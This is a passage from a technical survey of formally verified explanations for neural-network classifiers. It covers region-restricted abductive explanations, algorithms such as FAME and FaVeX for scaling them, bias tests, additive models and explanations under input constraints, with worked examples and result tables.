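La Malfa and colleagues needed a region because, without one, they expected most explanations of their text classifiers to consist of the entire text. The same would happen with the linear model if its features could take any real value. A large enough change to any one feature would outweigh the others and flip the label. Even feature 2, with a weight of only 1, would flip it at −2. The only sufficient explanation would therefore be all five features.

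Neural networks aren't linear, but they can behave just as badly on vectors far from any word they saw in training. For one review in the paper, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation with ε-balls already contains all ten words at ε = 0.1. Every larger ball includes the smaller one and its counterexamples, so the explanation can't get shorter as ε grows, even in the unbounded case.

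### The same prediction in four regions

The five-feature model can show what happens as a region grows. Suppose each feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and a free feature can move by at most ε from its value in the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The input scores 6 and the threshold is 5, so a set is sufficient if the free features can't lower the score by more than 1.

Feature 1 can lower the total by 5ε, feature 3 by 3ε and feature 4 by 2ε. Features 2 and 5 can't lower it, because they are already at their worst values.

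| ε | Largest fall with nothing fixed | Smallest explanation | Largest fall with it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | the empty set | 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | {1} | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | {1, 3} or {1, 4} | 0.6 or 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | {1, 3, 4} | 0 |

At ε = 0.05, no change within the region can flip the label, so no features need to be held fixed and the explanation is the empty set. Wu and colleagues say that a meaningful explanation then requires a larger ε. The empty set is still provably correct for the model, but it doesn't show a user which features matter.

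At ε = 0.18 the set {3, 4} is also subset-minimal. Fixing both features is enough, because feature 1 can then lower the total by only 0.9. Fixing just one is not enough, because the total can fall by 1.26 with only feature 3 fixed and by 1.44 with only feature 4 fixed. If all features have the same cost, {1} is preferred, but if feature 1 had a cost of 3 and the others a cost of 1 each, {3, 4} would be the optimal robust explanation.

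The model and the input are the same in every row, yet the explanation grows from no features to three. A short explanation may therefore result from a small region and be weak evidence of how many features the model relies on. Comparing the lengths of explanations from two methods also makes little sense unless both used the same region.

A set that is sufficient in a large region is also sufficient in every smaller region within it, because there are fewer completions to check. However, it may not stay minimal. For example, {1, 3, 4} is sufficient in all four rows but subset-minimal only in the last.

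Restricting abductive explanations to bounded regions also removes the partial stability they have over the whole space. For example, {1} is an explanation when ε = 0.18. If feature 3, which is free, changes from 0 to 0.05, the input scores 5.85. The region is centred on the input, so it moves too, and feature 3 can now reach 0.23. With feature 1 fixed, the total can fall to 4.95, just below the threshold, so {1} is no longer sufficient. The smallest explanations become {1, 3} and {1, 4}.

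### Two ways to search for the cheapest set

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms. Both generate candidate sets of words to hold fixed and use a verifier to check whether the label stays the same throughout the region.

One method is the hitting-set algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues, modified to choose the hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest one. On its own, it often failed to finish when ε or k was large because, as before, a counterexample that changes nearly every word rules out very few candidates.

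To get more useful counterexamples, the algorithm also searches for sparse adversarial attacks, which are inputs that flip the label by changing only a few words. The search picks words at random and moves their vectors in the direction that most weakens the prediction of the original label, while staying inside the region. When an attack succeeds, the search tries again with fewer words. The algorithm adds batches of these attacks to its list between calls to the verifier.

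In the running example at ε = 0.18, two sparse counterexamples leave {1} as the only single feature worth trying. One moves features 1 and 3, and the other moves features 1 and 4.

The random search doesn't weaken the guarantee. Each attack is a real counterexample within the region, so every robust explanation must include at least one of the words the attack changed. The algorithm still returns a set only after the verifier has proved it robust.

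The other algorithm comes from work by Dillig and colleagues (2012) on minimum satisfying assignments. Such an assignment sets some of a formula's variables, at the lowest total cost, so that the formula is true whatever values the others take. The algorithm looks for the highest-cost set of words that can all be free at once. The remaining words are the lowest-cost explanation.

It does this by branching. It picks a word and uses the verifier to check whether that word can be free along with those already freed. If so, it explores what else can be free. It then goes back and explores the case where the word stays fixed. It abandons a branch when freeing every remaining word would not beat the best set so far. A further step rules out words that can no longer be free given the choices already made.

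At ε = 0.18 with equal costs, the algorithm might begin by freeing feature 1, which can lower the total by 0.9. Features 3 and 4 then have to stay fixed, because freeing either as well could lower the total by more than 1. This branch ends with features 1, 2 and 5 free. In the other branch, feature 1 stays fixed and the other four can all be free together. The explanation is therefore {1}, because this branch frees more features.

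The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the text. La Malfa and colleagues reduced this number by trying high-cost words first, which helps only when words differ in cost.

### Forcing words in or out, and a test for bias

A user can require an explanation to include or exclude certain words. Requiring words never makes the problem unsolvable, because adding words to a robust explanation keeps it robust. La Malfa and colleagues use this to extend Anchors rules that fail their robustness check by adding as few words as possible.

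Excluding some words from an explanation can leave no robust explanation, and La Malfa and colleagues use this to test for bias. Some words are protected, meaning that they shouldn't affect the decision, such as a director's name in a film review. A decision is biased if changing only the protected words, within their regions, can flip the label. They prove that this happens exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word.

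Suppose first that some robust explanation contains no protected word. Any input that differs from the text only in protected words is then a completion of that explanation, so it keeps the label and the decision is unbiased. Conversely, suppose that every robust explanation contains a protected word. Then the set of all unprotected words is not robust, so some change to the protected words flips the label while the other words stay fixed.

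The proof also shows that the test takes much less computation than finding an optimal explanation. It needs one verifier query, with every unprotected word fixed and the protected words free to vary.

La Malfa and colleagues gave each protected word a larger weight than all the unprotected words combined. If the explanation with the lowest total weight still contains a protected word, every explanation does. For the input "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", they tried to exclude "Derrida" at ε = 0.05, but the algorithm returned seven of the ten words, including "Derrida". Moving the vector for that one word by at most 0.05 can therefore flip the label.

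A vector that flips the label exposes a real weakness in the model, but this may not be what most people mean by bias, because the vector need not correspond to another philosopher or to any word at all. A k-nearest-neighbour box also contains vectors that match no word, so a positive result may be a false alarm for real texts. A negative result covers all the neighbours in the box, but not names further away.

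The result also depends on the size of the region. Suppose feature 1 of the linear model is protected. At ε = 0.18 the decision passes, because {3, 4} is a robust explanation that excludes feature 1. At ε = 0.3 it fails, because feature 1 can lower the total by 1.5 on its own. Even at ε = 0.18, the smallest explanation is {1}, and a user who saw only that explanation might well conclude that the decision was biased.

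### The experiments on sentiment

La Malfa and colleagues tested their methods on 40 texts, half positive and half negative, from each of three standard collections: SST (short excerpts from film reviews), Twitter messages, and IMDB (longer film reviews). They deliberately included very polarised texts and difficult ones with double negatives or mixed feelings, so the sample was not random.

| | Twitter | SST | IMDB |
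|---|---|---|---|
| Words per explained text | 10–50 | 10–50 | 25–100 |
| Network parameters | 3,000–18,000 | 1,300–10,000 | 5,000–17,000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77–0.81 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.69–0.81 |

The networks had three to six layers. Some were fully connected and others were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filter along the text. Two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, processed the queries. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but used a lot of memory on convolutional ones, where Neurify was more efficient.

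Run times for ε-balls rose steeply with ε. La Malfa and colleagues report each result as a central value with a spread, such as a length of 5 ± 5 words. This seems to mean the range from lowest to highest, and the results below are read that way.

| ε | Explanation length | Time, minimum satisfying assignment | Time, hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–10 words | 0.2–16 | 0.01–127 |
| 0.05 | 1–10 words | 0.3–352 | 5–675 |
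| 0.1 | 5–10 words | 0.6–5,079 | 28–7,099 |

The paper doesn't give the unit of time. It is probably seconds, since the largest value is just under 7,200 and one of the paper's other tests had a two-hour limit. The slowest case would then have taken almost two hours, apparently for an input of only ten words. The minimum-satisfying-assignment algorithm had the lower maximum time at every ε.

For some values of ε, no explanation was found within the time limit. This is one reason most of their results use k-nearest-neighbour boxes, usually with k = 15 or 25. They also found k easier to interpret than ε. With these boxes, they could explain 100-word IMDB reviews.

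In one example from La Malfa and colleagues, the input is "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre", followed by four padding markers that fill the unused positions. At ε = 0.05, they list five smallest explanations, each with six entries. All five contain "strange" and "twisted", only two contain "brilliant", and each includes two or three padding markers.

These explanations are provably as short as possible, and they show that the network's decision depends on empty positions. That is useful to someone fixing the network, but it would probably baffle a reader who wants to know why the review got its label.

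La Malfa and colleagues report that more accurate networks, and networks trained on longer texts, tended to have explanations that fitted the sentiment better, whereas the explanations for weaker networks included words like "film" and "and". They give selected examples but no systematic measurement. The claim is still plausible, because a faithful explanation of a poor model should look poor.

### Explanations from robustness tools

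Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, extended the idea to any classifier whose inputs have a distance between them. A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set S such that

f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S and lies within distance ε of x.

If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the region is a box like the one in the running example. If it means the sum of all the changes, a larger change in one free feature leaves less room for changes in the others.

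Their example measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the features. A classifier takes three real numbers and returns 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only abductive explanation over the whole space is {1, 2, 3}, but {1} is enough within a distance of 1. With x₁ fixed at 1, 4x₁ equals 4, while x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3. Feature 1 has to stay in the explanation because moving x₁ to 0 or 2 changes the label.

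The definition ties explanations to adversarial robustness, one of the most studied properties of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of x that the model labels differently from x. A set of features S is sufficient within ε exactly when no adversarial example agrees with x on S. Each query in the deletion algorithm is therefore an ordinary robustness query with some features held fixed.

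Huang and Marques-Silva say that a robustness tool used in this way must let the user fix chosen features, never report a false adversarial example, and always find an adversarial example if one exists. A tool that runs out of time fails the last condition, but as with other solvers, the explanation loses only its guarantee of minimality.

Any improvement in tools for deciding robustness can therefore benefit explanations too. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as a trade-off in which the explanation may not hold over the whole feature space, but computing it is about as hard as deciding robustness, after accounting for the number of features.

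The duality between "why" and "why not" explanations also holds within the region. The features in which an adversarial example differs from the input always contain a contrastive explanation for the region. In the running example at ε = 0.18, changing features 1 and 3 together can flip the label, as can changing features 1 and 4, but changing any single feature cannot. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each are {1} and {3, 4}, which are the two abductive explanations found earlier.

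Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, note that if an input has no adversarial examples within ε, the empty set is its only distance-restricted abductive explanation, because there are no contrastive explanations to hit. Training that makes a model more robust around an input can therefore shrink the explanations at a given ε to the empty set, even if the model uses as many features as before.

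Whole-space explanations are a special case. If distance is the number of features that change, and ε is the total number of features, every input lies within the region.

### Check the definition behind the name

The meanings of these terms have shifted since 2021. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines an abductive explanation relative to whatever region the user chooses, and treats "distance-restricted explanation" as a synonym. Someone who knows only the 2019 definition could think such an explanation holds for every possible input, when it may hold only for very small changes to an image's pixels.

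The meaning of "optimal robust explanation" has changed too. Wu and colleagues use the term for any subset-minimal set in an ε-region. In the running example at ε = 0.18, {3, 4} is optimal by their definition but not by that of La Malfa and colleagues if all features have the same cost, because {1} has a lower total cost. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call their version of optimality local. They chose it because finding a smallest set often takes too much computation for large networks and images.

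Some verified explanations list the features that may change, whereas a sufficient explanation lists those that must stay fixed. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) presents a method for cases where one particular mistake would be especially dangerous, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The method picks the pixels most sensitive to that mistake and proves that changing them by up to ε, with all the others fixed, can't make the network output the dangerous label. The proof covers only the chosen mistake, so the same changes might still make the network read the stop sign as a "no passing" sign.

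## How large a neural network can be explained with an exact guarantee?

Deletion needs about one verifier query per feature, and in an image each pixel is a feature. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 1,024. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, one CIFAR-10 explanation could take 17 hours.

The size of network that researchers can explain with an exact guarantee depends on how much they want to prove. For networks with fewer than a hundred neurons, they have proved both sufficiency and subset-minimality over the whole feature space. For a network with about 230,000 neurons, they have proved sufficiency but not minimality, and only within a small region. This took one to two hours per image.

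Bassan and Katz made an early attempt to reduce the computation needed in 2022. They reused results between queries and proved bounds on explanation size that show how close an explanation is to the smallest possible. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the 2022 method as much slower than VeriX+, a 2024 successor to the VeriX method of Wu and colleagues. VeriX+ reduces the number of queries by trying to free whole blocks of features, and researchers compare most of the newer methods with it.

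### Settling easy queries without a solver

Simple arithmetic can answer many queries. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds such a step to the 2019 deletion algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues. Before calling the solver, the program works out the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no completion can change the prediction, so the program can drop the feature it is testing from the explanation.

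Their example network has two features, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The score for class A is h₁ + h₂ and the score for class B is h₁ − h₂. For the input (0.7, 0.2), A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, so the network predicts A. If x₂ is free to vary, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. A's score is then between 1.1 and 1.7 and B's is between 0.4 and 1.0, so A always wins and x₂ can be left out of the explanation. If x₁ is free instead, the two score ranges overlap, so the solver has to check whether A always wins.

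Overlapping ranges don't prove that a counterexample exists, because the calculated ranges are often too wide. In this example, A's score can't reach 1.7. That would require h₁ = 1.2, which happens only when x₂ is 0.5, and h₂ = 0.5, which happens only when x₂ is 0.2. With x₁ fixed at 0.7, A's score is always 1.4.

Even when the ranges overlap, they reduce the solver's work. If a neuron's range lies entirely above or below zero, its on/off switch in the constraints has only one possible setting, so the program can remove the switch. This removed between 32% and 68% of the switches in the experiments.

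The method returns the same explanations as the original algorithm. Gomes and colleagues report total times for a batch of inputs, which work out as follows per input:

| Network | Original | With range arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel digits, 6 layers of 12 neurons | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 459 s | 126 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8 neurons | 73 s | 122 s |

For the smallest MNIST network, the extra arithmetic took more time than it saved. This arithmetic now accounts for nearly all of the running time, although Gomes and colleagues say it adds little compared with the solver time it saves. For the six-layer MNIST network, the solver took 0.13 seconds of the 2,513 needed for 20 images. A more efficient implementation of the arithmetic would therefore probably help more than a faster solver.

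### Freeing many features at once

Gomes and colleagues still test features one at a time. Testing each feature separately and then freeing all that pass would be faster but unsafe. In the five-feature linear model with ε = 0.18, freeing either feature 1 or feature 3 alone can't flip the label, but freeing both can.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this by limiting the total drop in score that the whole batch of freed features can cause. In the linear model the limit is 1, the most that the score can fall without changing the label. Freeing features 1 to 5 individually can lower the score by up to 0.9, 0, 0.54, 0.36 and 0, respectively. Starting with the smallest drops, we can free features 2, 5, 4 and 3 for a total drop of 0.9. Freeing feature 1 as well would exceed the limit, so the explanation is {1}.

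A feature has no fixed effect on a neural network's output, so FAME uses a linear approximation to bound each feature's effect. For each rival label, it finds a linear function that is at least as large as the rival's lead over the predicted label throughout the region. The function's value at the input determines how much a batch of features can safely raise the function in total, and its coefficients determine how much each feature can raise it. If the batch's total stays within the limit for every rival, no rival can overtake the predicted label.

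With ten labels there are nine budgets, and finding the largest batch that fits all of them is NP-hard. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it calculates the largest share of any one budget that freeing the feature would use, then frees the feature with the smallest such share. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 20. A feature that uses 3 of each takes at most 30% of a budget, while one that uses 2 of the first and 8 of the second takes up to 40%, so FAME frees the first feature before the second. In a single round on four test networks, this rule was roughly ten times as fast as an exact search and left at most about nine more features in the explanation on average.

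The linear approximation gets looser as more features vary. If it is too loose, the budget is negative from the start and FAME can't free any features. FAME therefore begins with a smaller region in which at most m features can change at once, and frees a batch of up to m features. It then recalculates the approximation with that batch free and looks for another batch to free. When it finds none, it tests the remaining features one by one.

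Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an "abstract minimal" explanation. It is provably sufficient, and the linear approximation can't justify freeing any other single feature, though an exact verifier might still free some. To find out how many, they used adversarial attacks to confirm that some of the features were necessary, then passed the undecided ones to VeriX+.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
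|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

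The exact step removed fewer than nine features on average, so FAME's explanations were already close to minimal. The paper gives much larger "distances to minimality" for the MNIST networks, 44 and 104 features, but these match the number of features still undecided after the attacks. That number is the most that could have been superfluous, and nearly all of those features turned out to be necessary.

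This distance is measured to a nearby subset-minimal explanation, which may be much longer than the smallest one. For the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME followed by VeriX+ gave explanations that were on average 20 features longer than those from VeriX+ alone, although both methods are designed to produce subset-minimal explanations.

These four networks have only 20 ReLU neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional and two linear layers. VeriX+ always ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, one round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

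The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, including the final one-by-one tests. This lower average is puzzling because the final tests can only free more pixels, but the two averages may cover different sets of images. By either average, the explanation contains more than half of the image, and nothing shows that all those pixels are necessary.

### Explaining a smaller network first

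Shrinking the network also makes queries take less computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) does this by merging neurons that behave alike in the region around the input. Many of the paper's networks use sigmoid neurons, whose output flattens near 0 and 1. If a hundred of them stay close to 1 throughout the region, the smaller network can replace them with a single range of values.

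The smaller network outputs a range of scores for each label. The merging method guarantees that this range contains the original network's score for every input in the region. If the predicted label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, that label must also have the highest score in the original network. A set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original one.

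The reverse doesn't hold, because merging can make the ranges so wide that they overlap. One example in the paper has three features, three hidden neurons and the input (0, 1, 1), for which class 2 beats class 1 by 46 to 15. The example uses a simplified form of merging:

| Features fixed | Neurons merged | Class 1 score | Class 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
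| 3 | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
| 3 | two of the three | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

The smallest network is enough to show that features 2 and 3 together are sufficient, but showing that feature 3 alone is sufficient requires a slightly larger network. A minimal explanation for the smallest network would therefore include feature 2, which the original network doesn't need.

The algorithm of Bassan and colleagues deals with this by enlarging the network only when necessary. It starts with 10% of the neurons and tries to free a feature. If the smaller network is enough to prove that this is safe, the algorithm removes the feature from the explanation. Otherwise, it takes an input that seems to change the label and runs it through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature stays. If not, the algorithm adds another 10% of the neurons and tries again, up to the full network.

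At the end, every feature in the explanation has a real counterexample, which makes the explanation subset-minimal. Ordinary deletion would find the same explanation if it tested the features in the same order. A user who stops early gets a set that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

The savings were substantial. The MNIST network in these tests had seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and the other two were convolutional.

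| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Mean time, full network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time, starting small | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit in a separate test | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels left at the limit, full network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels left at the limit, starting small | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Even with the faster method, a traffic-sign explanation took almost three hours. The method also helped less on an MNIST network with ReLU neurons, where it reduced the average explanation after 20 seconds only from 440 to 380 pixels. It may help sigmoid networks more because sigmoid neurons are easier to merge once their outputs have flattened out.

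The regions are tiny, since on MNIST ε = 0.01 lets each free pixel change by only 1% of the range from black to white. Raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels. At ε = 0.01, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program tested the least sensitive pixels first, compared with 231 when it went through the image in order.

Bassan and colleagues reported 36 seconds per explanation for a network that helps an aircraft steer on the ground, compared with the 8,815 seconds Wu and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different verifiers, so merging neurons can't account for the whole speedup.

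### Reusing work between queries

Each query in the deletion algorithm differs from the previous one by only about one feature, yet a standard verifier starts from scratch every time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes FaVeX, an algorithm that reuses work from earlier queries.

The first is how FaVeX searches for counterexamples. When it frees another feature, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous query and varies only the new feature. This search is much smaller than one over all the free features, and it often finds a counterexample.

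The verifier proves that a label is safe by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether particular ReLU neurons are on or off. FaVeX also saves the list of cases from one query and starts the next query with it.

FaVeX also changes how deletion handles blocks of features. Like VeriX+, it tries to free a large block and cuts it in half if that fails. But once it reaches a single feature it can't free, it tests the remaining features one at a time. The features most likely to be unnecessary come first in the order, so by then few large blocks are left to free.

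On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, deleting features took an average of 688 seconds one at a time, 477 seconds in blocks and 30 seconds with FaVeX. The explanations had 287 features in each case. Most of the improvement came from the narrower search for counterexamples, which cut the time from 275 to 55 seconds when De Palma and colleagues added it.

### An explanation that admits what the verifier doesn't know

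De Palma and colleagues then tested a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, with a limit of 60 seconds per verifier query. Ordinary deletion found no counterexamples. It kept an average of 452 pixels of an MNIST image, each because the verifier timed out. The set was provably sufficient, but there was no evidence that any particular pixel was necessary.

Part of the problem is that when a query times out, deletion fixes the undecided feature again, which keeps the region small and counterexamples hard to find. De Palma and colleagues instead let undecided features keep varying in later queries, so the region grows until changing one more feature is enough to flip the label.

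Their method divides the features into three groups. "Invariants" are features that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction. "Counterfactuals" are features for which it found a counterexample, and "unknowns" are features on which it ran out of time. The counterfactuals and unknowns together form what is called a verifier-optimal robust explanation. If the verifier never runs out of time, there are no unknowns and the explanation is subset-minimal in the usual sense.

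An example network with nine features illustrates this. Ordinary deletion frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on 7, frees 8 and runs out of time on 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. The new method lets feature 7 keep varying, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}, and only feature 7 is not known to be necessary.

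| Network | Images | Method | Pixels in explanation | Pixels with a counterexample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST | ordinary | 248 | 0 | 45 min |
| | | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 461 | 0 | 150 min |
| | | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | ordinary | 452 | 0 | 239 min |
| | | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
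| | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 731 | 0 | 425 min |
| | | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The new explanations are barely longer, take much less time to compute, and separate the pixels with a counterexample from those without one. On one MNIST image, the pixels with counterexamples showed a recognisable change from one digit to another.

However, a counterexample means less here than in ordinary deletion, because the one for feature 8 may depend on feature 7 changing as well. Ordinary deletion had already proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient, so feature 8 isn't needed if feature 7 stays fixed. The longer explanation {6, 7, 8, 9} therefore contains a feature that the same verifier can prove unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues' formal definition is supposed to exclude such features, but their algorithm doesn't go back to check for them.

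If the counterfactuals are sufficient as a group, they are a subset-minimal explanation, because freeing any one of them allows a counterexample. But the verifier couldn't establish whether they are sufficient.

The sample was only ten images per dataset for the smaller network and three for the larger one. Both networks had special training that makes robustness easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain. Size also affected which shortcuts worked. Saving the verifier's cases didn't help on these networks, and testing blocks was usually slower than testing one feature at a time, because most blocks contained at least one necessary feature.

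### What survives when a verifier fails

If the verifier cannot resolve a query because it reaches a time limit or its bounds are too loose, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature being tested, so the explanation stays sufficient but may not be minimal.

The length of such an explanation depends on the verifier as well as the model. In experiments by Bassan and colleagues, explanations for the same MNIST network contained 409 or 204 pixels after 100 seconds, depending on how the program ran its queries. So a long explanation may mean that the network uses many pixels, or only that the verifier was slow.

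Timeouts affect the hitting-set algorithm, which looks for a smallest explanation, more than they affect deletion. To guarantee that its explanation is the smallest, the algorithm needs a definite answer about each candidate before it moves on to a larger one. If it skips a candidate because of a timeout and later finds a larger set that works, that set is sufficient but may not be the smallest. If every candidate times out, the algorithm produces no explanation, whereas deletion can still return the features it hasn't freed.

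Rounding errors can do more damage. Most solvers work with rounded numbers and accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. Running a false counterexample through the network easily exposes it. But a rounding error can also hide a real counterexample, and the program may then free a feature it should have kept, so the explanation isn't even sufficient. Deletion is especially prone to this error because it keeps freeing features until the worst completion is close to the decision boundary. Requiring the predicted label to win by a small margin reduces the risk.

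### Choosing a network that is easier to explain

For some types of neural network, even a cardinality-minimal explanation is within reach. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, studied networks that process each feature separately and add up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a small neural network with one input, and β₀ is a constant. With two labels, the model returns label 1 if the score is at least 0. The five-feature linear model has the same form, but each of its fᵢ is a straight line.

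Because the features don't interact, the ranking method for linear models works here too. For an input with label 1, the method ranks features by how far each could lower the score within its region, largest first. Replacing a feature in a sufficient set with a higher-ranked one keeps the set sufficient, so adding features from the top of the ranking until the set is sufficient gives a smallest explanation.

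The hard part is finding how far a curved function can fall. The algorithm only needs to estimate this precisely enough to rank the features. It uses a verifier to narrow down the largest possible fall for each feature, halving the range of possible values each time, until the ranges no longer overlap. If one feature's largest fall is between 0.8 and 1.0 and another's is between 0.3 and 0.6, the first is more damaging and the algorithm can stop. These queries take little compute because each involves only one small network, and they can run in parallel.

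The algorithm then uses another halving search to find how many features to fix. With 30 ranked features, this takes about five queries on the whole model, compared with 30 for ordinary deletion. Nearly equal features take longer to rank, but for ReLU networks the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the model.

Bassan and colleagues compared this algorithm with deletion on one medical dataset and two financial ones. They tried two feature orders for deletion, and the deletion figures below are for the one that gave shorter explanations.

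| Dataset | Additive algorithm | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the breast-cancer data, a user gets an explanation with four features instead of sixteen. On the credit data, deletion with a good feature order gave explanations almost as short as the new algorithm's, but took longer. The new algorithm was slower than deletion on the HELOC data.

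People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ at a number of sample points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether this could replace the verifier, using 1,000 evenly spaced points per query. Sampling took only 5 to 7 seconds, but 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the HELOC data were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points that changes the label.

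If the verifier runs out of time while ranking the features, the ranking may be wrong and the explanation may be longer than necessary. The explanation is still sufficient if the verifier confirms the final set of features on the whole model.

An additive model can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Researchers can let each component combine a few features, but ranking then stops working, and finding a smallest explanation becomes NP-hard even if each component combines only two features.

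For example, suppose that every feature is 0 in the input, and that the label changes if both features in any pair on a given list become 1. A sufficient explanation must then contain at least one feature from each pair. Whether a feature is worth fixing depends on which of its partners are already fixed, so no single ranking of the features gives a smallest explanation. Finding one is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy here, but it can become hard when some interactions raise the score and others lower it.

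### How far this is from a language model

In their 2025 study, Bassan and colleagues included one small language benchmark, a classifier of medical-safety texts, mainly to show that their method can run on something other than images. Explanations took about 0.7 seconds with or without the smaller networks and contained 6.7 features on average. The features seem to be numbers in an embedding of the whole sentence, so the explanations wouldn't show which words mattered.

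None of the experiments in this section used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The switches in Gomes and colleagues' constraints and the on/off cases in FaVeX are designed for ReLU neurons. A transformer also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and these products need different bounds. De Palma and colleagues say that extending their approach to other architectures at scale first requires better verifiers, and that the methods may need substantial changes to handle text because words are discrete.

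De Palma and colleagues' largest network has 17 million parameters, and each image still takes more than an hour even though the network was specially trained to be easier to verify. A language model with 7 billion parameters would be about 400 times as large.

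## Which inputs should a guarantee cover?

A proof over the whole feature space covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a hospital's program recommends a prenatal scan when a patient's record says both "pregnant" and "female". For a pregnant woman, the only abductive explanation is {pregnant, female}. The deletion algorithm can't drop "female", because the program wouldn't recommend a scan for a pregnant man. If the hospital's table contains no pregnant men, "pregnant" alone is enough to guarantee the recommendation for every patient in the table.

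A bounded region around the input can still contain impossible combinations. The alternative is to state which inputs are possible and prove the guarantee only for those.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

Let C be the set of inputs that satisfy some known constraints, such as "every pregnant patient is female". A set S is sufficient under the constraints if

f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S that belongs to C.

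An abductive explanation under constraints is a subset-minimal set of feature values that guarantees the label for every input the constraints allow. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) showed that these explanations are the prime implicants of the statement "if the input is possible, the model returns this label". One can therefore add the constraints to the solver's list and run the deletion algorithm as before.

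Giving impossible inputs the opposite label makes explanations longer, because every impossible input becomes a counterexample. When Gorji and Rubin considered this for a model of head-injury outcomes, the explanation had to mention every category of every categorical variable.

A set that is sufficient over the whole space stays sufficient under constraints, just as it does over a smaller region, but it may no longer be minimal. The shortest explanation can therefore get shorter but not longer.

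The reduction in explanation size can be large. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu and colleagues extracted constraints from training data as if-then rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married". The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for their census models.

| Model | Abductive, no constraints | Abductive, with constraints | Contrastive, no constraints | Contrastive, with constraints |
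|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
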